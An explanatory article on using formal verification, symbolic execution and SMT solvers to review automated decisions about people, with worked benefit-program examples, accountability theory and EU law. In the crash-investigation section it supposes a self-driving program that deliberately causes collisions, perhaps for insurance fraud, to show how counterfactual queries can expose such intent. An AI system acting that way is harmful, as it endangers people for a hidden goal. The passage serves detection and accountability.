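# Formal verification and program analysis for human review of automated decisions

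## What is formal analysis of a decision program, and what can a reviewer ask of it?

Formal analysis of a decision program uses mathematical logic to establish what the program does on every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. An analyst translates the program into logical formulas and uses them to answer an exact question, such as whether a benefit system could ever refuse a person whose income is below the limit. When the analysis succeeds, it yields either a proof that this cannot happen or a concrete case in which it does. Engineers developed the methods for hardware and software, and the aviation industry uses them to prove that flight software will not crash. Using them to review decisions about people is newer, and much of that work is still research.

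### Automated decisions and the people who review them

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or physical actions. It includes the code that prepares the software's inputs and acts on its outputs. Such systems select tax returns for audit, approve loans, assess benefit claims and steer cars. The controller is the person, company or public body that runs the system and is accountable for it. A reviewer is anyone who checks the system's decisions, such as a caseworker, auditor, regulator, lawyer or judge.

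Official definitions can be narrower. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists or replaces human judgment in federal administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the rules apply even where an officer makes the final decision, but excludes software that only automates calculations or applies a clear statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Such software is the easiest to analyse formally, but its errors can still be serious. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) notes that Canada's Phoenix payroll system caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants.

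People review automated decisions before deployment, case by case, and after a complaint or a harm. The 2023 version of the Canadian rules provides for all three. Outside experts must examine higher-impact systems before launch. High-impact decisions require a human in the loop, which here means a person who intervenes at set points and makes the final decision. Afterwards, the client can challenge the outcome through whatever channels exist, and the government keeps a right to inspect and test proprietary software for an audit, an investigation or a court case. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a June 2025 update strengthened the provisions on testing and monitoring.

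Formal analysis can serve each kind of review, though the questions differ. An expert reviewing a program before launch asks about all possible applicants, a caseworker asks about one, and an investigator looking into a harm asks what would have changed the outcome. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that the work done before launch largely determines how much anyone can find out later, because designers can build in the evidence that oversight will need.

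Formal analysis also depends on whether people wrote the decision logic as rules, such as an income limit, a residence requirement or a list of exceptions, or whether it sits in a learned model, whose behaviour was fitted to data or rewards. Kroll and colleagues point out that the source code of a learned system shows the learning method and not the rule that emerged from the data, so a reviewer learns very little from it. Most real systems combine written rules and learned models. A lender may score applicants with a learned model, but ordinary code fetches the income figure, converts it to a monthly amount, compares the score with a cut-off and sends the letter. Even if the model is correct, the decision can be wrong if the surrounding code misuses it, so Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, analyse the whole program as it runs.

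### What a test leaves open

The usual way to check software is to run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Testing takes little effort and finds many faults, but testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a correct result for one input does not guarantee a correct result for another, even one that differs slightly. Reading the code does not reliably find the faults that testing misses. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that exposed much of the internet to attack, remained for two years in code that anyone could read. Kroll and colleagues note that even the best commercial tools for finding that class of error had missed it.

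Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, such as "never refuse an applicant whose income is at or below the limit". Once a property is proved, testing it is unnecessary because every test would pass. But the proof covers only what the specification states. A program that refers every applicant to a caseworker and never pays anybody would satisfy the example above. Laws are also often imprecise, sometimes deliberately, so people may still disagree about whether a specification captures the policy behind it.

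Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, call an analysis sound if it misses no violation, and complete if every violation it reports is real. A reviewer can treat a report of "no violations found" as a proof only if the analysis is sound. If it is sound but incomplete, she will spend some of her time on false alarms, but an unsound analysis can lead her to believe that a faulty program is safe.

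### The three paths of a benefit program

A small benefit program, for example, refuses an applicant whose monthly income exceeds 1,500. If the income is within the limit but the applicant has been resident for less than 12 months, the program refers the case to a caseworker. Otherwise it grants the benefit.

```
if income > 1500:         refuse
else if residence < 12:   refer
else:                     grant
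```

If the computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are 2^64 possible pairs of income and residence. A machine running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

Symbolic execution avoids this by running the program on unknowns instead of values. In the scheme that Baldoni and colleagues describe, the engine keeps track of the next statement, of what each variable holds in terms of the unknowns, and of a formula that collects the assumptions made so far. That formula starts out as simply "true". Let i stand for income and r for months of residence. On the first line nothing settles whether i > 1500, so the engine splits the run in two. One run adds i > 1500 to its formula, reaches "refuse" and stops. The other adds the opposite, i ≤ 1500, and moves on to the second line, where it splits again on r < 12. When all the runs have ended, each has a path condition,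 the logical formula that describes exactly the inputs that lead the program down that path (∧ means "and"):

| Path condition | Outcome | An input that takes this path |
|---|---|---|
| i > 1500 | refuse | i = 1800, r = 8 |
| i ≤ 1500 ∧ r < 12 | refer | i = 1200, r = 8 |
| i ≤ 1500 ∧ r ≥ 12 | grant | i = 1200, r = 30 |

Every possible applicant satisfies exactly one of these conditions. According to *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), one symbolic run may correspond to many real ones, and if every path works correctly then the program is correct. A reviewer can therefore do three short checks instead of running 2^64 tests.

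The technique dates from the mid-1970s, but for decades it was hard to use. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) recounts that King, who did some of the early work, found the theorem provers of the time too weak for even modest programming languages. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers made the technique practical. An SMT solver checks whether a formula over numbers, bits and similar data has a solution, and gives an example if it does. The engine calls one at each split to discard branches that no input could take. Microsoft's guide to Z3, a widely used solver, lists three possible results: *sat*, when some values make the formula true (the solver provides them on request); *unsat*, when no values do; and *unknown*.

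### Three questions for the solver

To question the benefit program, an analyst joins the three paths into one formula. Write d for the decision and ∨ for "or":

Π(i, r, d) = (i > 1500 ∧ d = refuse) ∨ (i ≤ 1500 ∧ r < 12 ∧ d = refer) ∨ (i ≤ 1500 ∧ r ≥ 12 ∧ d = grant)

**Can the program refuse anyone with an income of 1,500 or less?** The way to prove a claim with a solver, as Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, explain, is to assert its opposite and check that no solution exists. The analyst hopes that no such refusal can occur, so she asks for one:

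Π(i, r, d) ∧ i ≤ 1500 ∧ d = refuse

Only the first part of Π allows a refusal, and it requires i > 1500, which contradicts i ≤ 1500. The solver therefore returns *unsat*, which means that no applicant with i ≤ 1500 can be refused.

If the programmer had typed "≥ 1500" where the policy says "exceeds 1,500", the same query would return *sat*, with i = 1500 as the example. A test with a random 32-bit income would hit that exact value about once in 4.3 billion tries. An experienced tester would try the boundary deliberately, but she has to know where the boundaries are, which is much harder in a program with hundreds of interacting rules. The solver can find the error without being given the boundaries.

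The proved "no" covers only refusals by the program, so a caseworker who receives a referred case may still refuse it. It also applies to the income figure the program receives, which may differ from what the person earns. If the code that reads the application form mistakenly passes on annual instead of monthly income, the program receives 12,000 for an applicant who earns 1,000 a month and refuses the application, even though the proof is still valid. An analysis that also covers the input code can catch this mistake.

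**What would have changed this refusal?** An applicant with an income of 1,800 and 8 months of residence has received a refusal. A question about what a system might or would have done had its inputs been different is a counterfactual query. In its simplest form it asks for new values i′ and r′ with a different outcome:

Π(i′, r′, d′) ∧ d′ ≠ refuse

This is satisfiable, but the solver may return any solution. For example, zero income and zero months of residence would lead to a referral, which is a correct answer but doesn't help the applicant. The reviewer can get a more useful answer by fixing residence at 8 months and, if the solver supports optimization, asking for the highest income that avoids refusal. The result is 1,500, so the applicant would have been referred if their income had been 300 lower. If she asks instead for a grant with residence still at 8 months, the solver returns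 *unsat*. To receive the benefit automatically, this applicant would have needed both the lower income and four more months of residence.

Judson and colleagues distinguish what a system *might* have done from what it *would* have done. A "might" claim needs only one suitable case, while a "would" claim has to hold in every case the question allows. If this applicant's income had been 1,500 or less and her residence could have been any length, the program might have granted the benefit. It is false that it would have, because 8 months of residence is a counterexample.

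**Could a change in residence alone have done it?** Now the reviewer fixes the income at 1,800 and leaves residence free:

Π(1800, r′, d′) ∧ d′ ≠ refuse

The solver returns *unsat*. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2016) describes the design that most solvers share. The solver first treats each comparison as a true-or-false statement, ignoring the arithmetic, and looks for a combination of truth values that fits the logical structure. To avoid refusal, "the income is at most 1,500" and "the income is 1,800" must both be true. They are compatible at this stage, so the solver passes them to a separate procedure for arithmetic, which rejects the pair. The solver then records that they can never both be true. With this rule added, no combination of truth values is left.

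Many solvers can also report an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory by itself. If the reviewer had added that residence must lie between 0 and 600 months, the core could leave that constraint out, because the conflict is entirely about income. With this result, the reviewer can prove that a letter advising the applicant to try again after a year of residence would be wrong, whereas she could only have suspected it after trying 12, 24 and 120 months by hand.

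The same method partly works when some of the logic is learned. Suppose the program also refuses anyone whose risk score from a learned model is above 0.7. The solver can prove that the written code refuses nobody with a score of 0.7 or below and an income within the limit. To analyze who gets such a score, the analyst would have to translate the model into logic too, and there is usually no written rule for what the scores should be.

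### Running on real inputs, and building programs to order

Symbolic execution often gets stuck on real software because programs call outside components whose code the analyst does not have, and some calculations are too hard for the solver. Concolic execution (a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic") runs the program on real inputs while recording path conditions, then solves for new inputs that take other paths. On the benefit program, it might start with an income of 1,200 and 30 months of residence. The program grants the benefit, and the tool records i ≤ 1500 ∧ r ≥ 12. Negating r ≥ 12 and solving gives, say, i = 1200 and r = 0, which leads to a referral. Negating i ≤ 1500 gives i = 1501 and a refusal. Each path now has a test case that a caseworker or lawyer can compare with the regulations. Goutagny and colleagues built a tool that does this for tax and benefit law, and it generated 186,390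 test cases for the French housing benefits in under seven hours of computing time.

Concolic execution gives up some certainty in return. If a branch depends on the result of an outside component, the tool may never find an input that takes it. If it doesn't, the lack of a reported fault is not evidence that the branch is correct. Sometimes an input also follows a different path than the tool predicted. Baldoni and colleagues cite one report in which this happened more than 60% of the time.

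Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, from examples or from another system's behaviour. A full specification of the benefit rules would be enough to reconstruct the program, but the three sample inputs in the table would not, because a program with an income limit of 1,600 gives the same results for all three. Synthesis from examples therefore needs a further check. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a language model writes rules about who may access which data, and a solver compares them with a target that was computed from reviewed documents and fixed before the model started writing. A reviewer can then rely on the comparison and concentrate on checking the target, without having to trust the language model.

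### Why no tool can decide every question about every program

The benefit program is easy to analyse because it has no loops and only compares its inputs with fixed numbers. No tool can answer even the question about refusals below the income limit for every program. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every question of logical deduction. Turing's best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish on a given input.

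No tool can determine, for every program, whether it ever refuses an applicant with an income of 1,500 or less. For any program A and input x, we can write a new program that runs A on x, ignores the result, and then refuses everybody. The new program refuses low-income applicants exactly when A finishes on x. A tool that could always tell whether it refuses them would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

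The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It does not prevent anyone from proving properties of a particular program or a restricted class of programs, and practical work depends on such proofs.

One way around this problem is to restrict the program. Goutagny and colleagues observe that tax and benefit computations contain no loops or recursion, so they have finitely many paths. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) went further in *Cedar* and designed a language around the restriction. Developers use Cedar to write rules about who may access what, and Amazon Web Services uses it at scale. It has no general loops, and its rules translate into formulas that a solver can always decide in principle. Answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average in the examples Cedar's designers tried. Because the language is restricted, some programs cannot be written in it.

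One use Cutler and colleagues describe is comparing two versions of a policy. A reviewer of the benefit program could use such a comparison to find changes that nobody decided to make, whether or not they are improvements. Suppose a programmer, only meaning to tidy up the code, puts the residence check before the income check. A query for any input on which the old and new versions disagree returns *sat*, with an example such as an income of 1,800 and 8 months of residence. The old version refuses this person, and the new one refers her to a caseworker.

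Another way round is to restrict the question to arithmetic that solvers can decide, such as adding unknown whole numbers, comparing them and multiplying them by constants. Microsoft's guide to Z3 warns that when integer formulas multiply unknowns by each other, no procedure is both correct and certain to finish. A benefit program that multiplied an unknown income by an unknown number of household members would produce such a formula. Judson and colleagues avoid this problem by treating numbers as the computer does, as fixed-length strings of bits, so that only finitely many values exist. They also have the investigator state a time window in which the decision must occur, which rules out endless runs.

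Where a program does need an open-ended loop, an analyst can help the solver by proposing an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and stays true after each round. Finding a good one can take skill. Suppose the benefit program adds up an applicant's payslips, however many there are. The invariant could be that after k rounds, the running total is the sum of the first k payslips. The solver then only has to check that this is true at the start and that an arbitrary round keeps it true, which proves it for any number of payslips.

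Even a decidable question can take too long to answer. *Zorya* (2025) notes that each branch in a program can double the number of paths. Thirty independent yes-or-no checks, which is not many for a benefit scheme, give more than a billion paths. Analysts can often encode a stretch of loop-free code as a single formula instead of listing its paths, but the solver's running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case. A partial search that runs out of time is still a good way to find faults, but it cannot rule them out.

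Monniaux remarks that a highly optimised solver is likely to contain bugs. To guard against them, the solver can write out its proof step by step, and a separate, much simpler program can check it. This is useful to an auditor or a court because the controller can run the computationally demanding search on its own machines and the reviewer can check the proof on hers.

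## What kinds of accountability can a formal result provide?

A checked proof gives an auditor or a court one exact fact about a program. How much that fact helps to hold the controller accountable depends on what accountability means, which is not agreed. Computer scientists mostly use the word for being able to detect that a rule was broken and trace who broke it. Political scientists and lawyers tend to mean a relationship in which someone has to explain a decision to people who can do something about it.

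### Publishing the source code

Legal scholars have called for more transparency about automated decisions since the 1990s. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the source code, the obvious response, is often neither necessary nor sufficient.

Disclosure is insufficient partly because most people cannot read code. But even a person who understands the published rule doesn't know whether the agency used it in her case. Someone selected for a tax audit may wonder whether an official singled her out. To rule that out from disclosure alone, she would need the source code, the input data and details of anything else on the machine that could have altered the program. Some faults are also invisible to people who check only their own cases. Discrimination shows up when someone compares many cases, and a person who benefited from a misapplied rule has little reason to report it.

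France has tried to provide accountability through publication. *Accountable Software Systems*, Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues' report on a 2023 research seminar, includes an account by Denis Merigoux, a computer scientist who studied the country's housing benefits. The law requires the benefits agency to publish its code, which dates from 1995 and which Merigoux calls unreadable. The agency must also publish a summary, but it reduces about 300 pages to two, and the special cases it omits together cover the entire population.

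Kroll and colleagues argue that an agency often does not need to publish a program, because it can prove facts about the program without revealing it. For example, it can use a cryptographic commitment to fix a rule in advance and show later that it followed the rule. This matters when publishing the rule would teach tax cheats how to avoid an audit, or when the evidence includes other people's private data. But a proof covers only the property someone chose to check, and outsiders who cannot see the rule may not think to ask about the right property.

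Kroll and colleagues want designers to build systems that can demonstrate procedural regularity, which means that the controller decided every case by the same announced procedure, correctly applied. They work through a redesign of the US diversity visa lottery as an example. The same approach extends to some policy choices, such as a requirement that a hiring system may record an applicant's gender for statistics but may not use it to screen applicants. Suppose the benefit program also received the applicant's gender, g. An analyst could then ask for two applicants who differ only in gender and get different decisions:

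Π(i, r, g, d) ∧ Π(i, r, g′, d′) ∧ d ≠ d′

If the solver returns *unsat*, changing gender alone never changes the decision. The program could still disadvantage women through the residence rule, if women in that country tend to have lived there for less time. Kroll and colleagues also accept that procedural regularity does not show that a rule is good policy. A program that refused everyone would be procedurally regular if that were the announced rule.

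### From prevention to punishment

Computer security has traditionally relied on prevention, such as passwords. *Accountability in Computing* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2020) describes cases where prevention would do harm. A doctor treating an emergency patient may need records from another medical practice. It is better to give her access, log it and penalise her later if there was no emergency. Feigenbaum and colleagues place accountability mechanisms on a timeline that runs from prevention through violation, detection, evidence, and judgment or blame to punishment.

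Formal results fit mainly into the earlier part of this scale. A proof that the benefit program never refuses anyone within the income limit is a form of prevention. If the agency logs its decisions, a reviewer can check each one against the formula Π to detect wrong decisions and provide evidence of them. Formal methods can also help designers decide what to log. A complete log may be impossible to store or too long to audit, so Feigenbaum and colleagues would like proofs that a smaller log still contains enough evidence to establish a violation. For the benefit program, it would be enough to log the two inputs, the outcome and the exact version of the code.

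The later stages are more controversial. Feigenbaum and colleagues count a system as accountable if people who violate its policy end up worse off, even if no judge is involved and nobody notices the violation. Some auctions work like this, because a bidder who misstates what an item is worth to him can only lose by it. Critics call this deterrence rather than accountability, since nobody asks the violator to account for the violation. The objection seems right for decisions about people. An applicant who was wrongly refused a benefit wants the agency to explain and correct its decision, and an automatic penalty wouldn't make the agency do either.

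### Finding who caused a violation

*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) defines accountability precisely enough for software to check it. The definition applies to protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages, such as the steps by which applicants submit data and an agency returns decisions. It starts from a property that should always hold, for example "every decision follows from the announced rule". A protocol provides accountability for that property if it always correctly identifies the parties who caused a violation.

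A set of parties S counts as a cause under three conditions:

- A violation occurred, and everyone in S deviated from the protocol.
- The violation would still have occurred if all the other deviating parties had behaved honestly.
- No smaller set within S meets both of these conditions.

Suppose two officials each hold half of the key to a confidential file, and both leak their halves. Neither leak would have opened the file by itself, so the cause is the pair. In symbols, for a run t of the protocol:

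causes(t) = { S : φ fails in t, and S is minimal such that some run t′ has r(t, t′), dishonest(t′) = S, and φ fails in t′ }

Here t′ is an alternative run in which only the parties in S are dishonest, and r(t, t′) means that t′ is a relevant alternative to what actually happened. A verdict function names the parties to blame after each run. It provides accountability if verdict(t) = causes(t) for every possible run t. When nobody violates φ, both sets are empty and the function blames nobody.

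The verdict depends heavily on r, the relation that determines which alternatives to the actual events count. Künnemann and colleagues describe a hospital where a doctor can request an improper action directly or get the chief of medicine to approve it. If the two collude and use the approval route, most people would blame both. But the doctor could have acted alone by the direct route, and if that alternative counts, the minimal set contains only the doctor, so the chief is not blamed. Künnemann and colleagues avoid this by considering only alternatives in which the trusted monitoring software follows the same route as it did in reality. Researchers on causation have no agreed rule for choosing which alternatives are relevant, so even a machine-checked verdict rests on human judgment.

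For some protocols no correct verdict function exists. Suppose an employer sends a salary figure to the benefits agency and also to the applicant, who must forward it, and the agency receives two different figures. Either the employer sent two figures or the applicant changed one, and the agency can't tell which. Künnemann and colleagues analysed an abstract protocol of this form with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols, and found a counterexample to each possible verdict. When they required the sender to sign the figure and the intermediary to forward the signature, Tamarin proved that blaming the sender is always correct.

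They also examined a protocol that Kroll had designed to let, for example, taxpayers check a tax authority's computations. Earlier work had found that a taxpayer could falsely accuse the authority of cheating. Künnemann and colleagues added signatures and a second record of the taxpayer's input, and proved that the repaired protocol holds both sides accountable. Anyone who has the taxpayer's claim and the public log, such as a journalist, can compute the verdict.

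The original method needed a fixed list of parties, which is awkward for an agency that does not know how many people will apply. Morio and Künnemann (2020) removed that restriction in *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*. They stress that no method can find every dishonest party, because some follow the protocol exactly and others deviate in hidden or harmless ways. The definition therefore covers only those who caused a violation.

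It also assumes that φ holds whenever everyone follows the protocol. If an agency announces an unlawful rule and applies it faithfully, every decision follows from the announced rule and nobody has deviated, so the correct verdict is that nobody is to blame.

### Answering to a forum

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal sanctions. Many ombudsmen cannot impose any, yet they are often effective at securing redress. But if no consequences are possible, Bovens thinks the actor is merely providing information. He regards transparency as an important prerequisite for accountability but not sufficient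 for it, because there may be no particular forum scrutinising what the actor publishes.

A program cannot be the actor in an accountability relationship. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that machines feel neither remorse nor pain, so sanctioning them is pointless. Their formal model links each component of a system to people and companies. Someone is responsible for a component if they know about it and can correct what it does. Under one of the three definitions the paper formalises, that person is accountable for an event if the component caused it.

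Kacianka and Pretschner illustrate the model with a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car, for which both the company and the safety driver could be blamed. Video and testimony showed what the driver did, but Kacianka and Pretschner expected it to be much harder to find out what Uber had done and when it knew of a problem. Formal analysis of the car's software could help establish what caused the crash, but investigators would still need documents and witnesses to find out who knew what.

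### What EU law requires

European Union law contains elements of all these ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where a controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

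The word "solely" limits these rights. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that most deployed systems fall outside them because a person plays some part, and that the phrase "human in the loop" often hides how small that part is. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned a German agency whose credit scores banks use in loan decisions. The court noted, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An analysis of only the bank's code would therefore miss the legally relevant decision.

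The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation of an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The assessment company told her that it had given certain data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the formula, her value for each factor, and other scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

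The CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". A complex formula does not meet that standard. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

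The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting their output and overriding or stopping them. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so the simple benefit program would probably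 fall outside the Act, but the GDPR would still apply.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data but not purely financial loss, so it could help the victim of a car crash but not someone wrongly refused a benefit.

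### Matching legal demands to formal results

The benefit program can illustrate the kind of result that would serve each demand, even where the particular law would not cover it.

| Legal demand | Formal result | Example from the benefit program |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers who understand the system's limits (AI Act, Article 14) | Proof of a property | It never refuses an applicant with an income of 1,500 or less. |
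| Disclosure of relevant evidence (Product Liability Directive) | Evidence about one decision | The logged income was 1,800, which satisfies the path condition for a refusal. |
| An explanation (GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86) | A reason for a decision | An income 300 lower would have led to a referral. A longer residence alone would have changed nothing. |
| A causal link between defect and damage (Product Liability Directive) | Attribution of a cause | An applicant with 30 months of residence earns 1,000 a month. The input code passed on her annual income, and without that error she would have received the benefit. |

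The closest match is between a counterfactual query and the CJEU's suggestion of telling applicants how different personal data would have changed the result. The answer fits into one plain sentence, and the solver can prove it. An authority could also run the query on a secret formula and give the applicant only the answer. This would have helped in the Austrian case, where the explanation contradicted the score, if the company had supplied the program and data it actually used. But a true counterfactual can still be a poor explanation, because there are usually several and a controller could pick one that the applicant can do nothing about. The CJEU also requires the controller to explain which personal data it used and how, which a single counterfactual does not show.

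A proof is less decisive in a liability case. Rüdiger Wilhelmi, a law professor whose talk Könighofer and colleagues summarise, explains that courts decide how much safety people may expect from a product. They normally treat industry standards as a minimum and can demand more. A carmaker could therefore prove that its software meets every clause of a standard and still be held liable. Wilhelmi adds that disclosure duties and a shifted burden of proof make the producer responsible for a product's opacity. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to build software they can analyse after an accident, since they may otherwise be unable to rebut a presumption against them.

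Accountability includes some demands that no proof can meet. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts formulating standards for judging conduct and being able to sanction misconduct among its tasks. A solver can check whether the benefit program respects an income limit of 1,500, but not whether that limit is fair. If someone writes down a standard of fairness, the solver can test the program against it, but that standard also needs to be justified. In some cases, Article 22 requires the controller to listen to an applicant's side of the story, and a proof cannot replace that or compensate her. If the rule is unlawful, a proof that the agency applied it correctly may help her challenge it, but she still needs a court with the power to set it aside.

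## How can an investigator question a program after it has caused harm?

When a driver causes a crash, lawyers can ask her what she saw and what she would have done if the other car had behaved differently. They can't question a program directly, but a solver can work out from its code what it would have done. Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid (SMT-based Oracle for Investigating Decisions) to do this. An investigator, such as a lawyer or regulator working with engineers, starts from the log of a decision that led to harm. She then asks a series of questions about that decision and about similar situations that never happened, and soid gives a proved answer to each.

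The tool is for cases where nobody can fully specify what the program should have done. An investigator can work without a full specification after a harm, because she only needs to find out how the program behaves around one moment.

### One crash with three explanations

The main example is a simulated crash at a junction. A car approaching from the side has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. A self-driving car enters the junction, the other car goes straight, and the two collide. The self-driving car is at fault because it did not have the right of way. A tool that checked its behaviour against traffic rules would report only that violation.

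The same violation could have at least three causes. The program may have been careful and relied on the turn signal, as human drivers commonly do. It may have been impatient and entered regardless of the risk. Or it may have been pathological and entered junctions to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. The controller's liability could be very different in each case, although whether any of these patterns amounts to intent is a separate question. An explanation in words might not help an investigator tell them apart. Judson and colleagues point out that the careful program and the pathological one could both come with the explanation that moving would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

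They propose two counterfactual questions instead. The first is whether a different turn signal could have kept the car waiting. If so, the program took the signal into account, which fits the careful explanation. If not, the second question is whether the car would have waited had it arrived first and the other car not been signalling a turn. An impatient program would enter the empty junction, while a pathological one might wait to lure the other car into its path.

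### From the log to a family of scenarios

The investigator first looks through the log for the critical moment, which here is the time step when the car releases its brakes. The log lists every input the program had at that moment, including the readings from outside, such as positions and signals, and the data the program had stored. She writes them down as a series of equalities:

`agent1_pos_x = 1.376 ∧ … ∧ agent1_signal = RIGHT`

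Here agent1 is the other car, and F (for "facts") is the whole formula. To write F, the investigator needs to know what the inputs mean, but not how the code uses them.

Next she can replace one value with another, for instance by moving the other car from 1.376 to 1.250. She can also relax an equality into a range, such as 1.0 ≤ `agent1_pos_x` ≤ 1.5, and leave the rest as it was. The relaxed formula, C, describes every scenario in that range, and one query covers them all.

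The family also contains what actually happened, so the tool excludes it by adding ¬F ("not F"). Suppose the benefit program refused an applicant with an income of 1,800, and a reviewer asks whether it might also have refused her at some other income between 1,400 and 1,900. Without the exclusion, the solver could return 1,800, which the reviewer already knew. But the exclusion removes only that exact state. If the other car's position can vary, the family still contains a scenario in which it stands at 1.3760001, and the solver may return that scenario.

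Philosophers who write about counterfactuals often require the imagined situation to be similar to the real one. Judson and colleagues considered using a numerical measure of distance to enforce this, but thought a good measure would be extremely hard to define for complex physical and social situations. They instead leave the investigator to choose sensible scenarios, but require her to keep the history before the critical moment unchanged. At that moment she may "wave a magic wand" and put the other car somewhere it could not have reached. But if the program also stores earlier sensor readings and she leaves those unchanged, it will receive data in which the car's position changes suddenly.

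*soid* (2024), by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, describes two ways to enter a query. An engineer can write it as a few short Python functions that list the variables, constrain the outside inputs and the stored data, exclude what actually happened, and state the behaviour in question. For the driving example, an investigator can instead use a web interface that shows her no formulas. She picks the moment with a slider, changes the scenario through menus and asks whether the car "might" or "would" move or stop.

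### What the solver checks

The tool then runs the program symbolically, but only on inputs that satisfy C. A symbolic execution engine called KLEE does this part, in a version called KLEE-Float if the program calculates with decimal fractions. The result is a formula Π that describes what the program can do in those scenarios. Z3 then solves the query. (One sentence in the tool paper has the two the wrong way round, with Z3 executing and KLEE solving. The abstract and the technical sections have it right.)

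Finally, the investigator specifies the behaviour they are asking about, written β. For example, `move = 0` means that a car stays where it is. There are three kinds of query. A formula is valid if it is true for all values of its variables, and → means "implies".

| Query | Question | Answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Did the program do β? | (F ∧ Π) → β is valid |
| Would | Would it have done β in every scenario of the family? | (C ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β is valid |
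| Might | Might it have done β in at least one? | (C ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) ∧ ((C ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β) is satisfiable |

The formula for "might" looks complicated, but it reduces to something simple. Write X for C ∧ ¬F ∧ Π, so that the formula becomes X ∧ (X → β). The second part is true when X is false or β is true. The first part rules out that X is false, so β must be true:

X ∧ (X → β) = X ∧ (¬X ∨ β) = (X ∧ ¬X) ∨ (X ∧ β) = X ∧ β

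The solver therefore only has to search the family for a scenario in which the program does β. If it finds one, it returns the details.

The same kind of search can answer a "would" query by looking for a counterexample in which X holds and β does not. For example, the car would always have moved if and only if it is false that it might have stayed. The investigator therefore gets a concrete scenario when a "might" claim is true or a "would" claim is false. Otherwise she gets only the answer, because no such scenario exists.

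If the investigator writes constraints that contradict each other, the family is empty and every "would" claim about it is true. The solver would confirm both that the car would always have moved and that it would always have stayed. She can rule this out by first checking that X has a solution.

### Building up a set of proved facts

Each answer goes into a set of facts, together with the scenario or family it applies to. The investigator reads the answer, decides what to ask next, and stops when she thinks she understands the program well enough. The extended version of the paper calls this loop CLEAR, for counterfactual-guided logic exploration and abstraction refinement. It needs a human in the loop to choose the questions. The facts do not include a verdict on who is to blame.

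The name CLEAR alludes to an older method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). CEGAR checks a property on a simplified model of a program, one that allows more behaviour than the real program does. If the model violates the property in a way the real program could not, the software refines the model and tries again. In CLEAR, the investigator starts out knowing nothing about the program, so any behaviour seems possible, and each answer narrows the possibilities. CEGAR can run unattended because someone has stated the property to prove, but in an investigation no one has, so a person must decide what is relevant. Judson and colleagues suggest that CEGAR techniques could one day propose informative scenarios, but so far the connection is theoretical.

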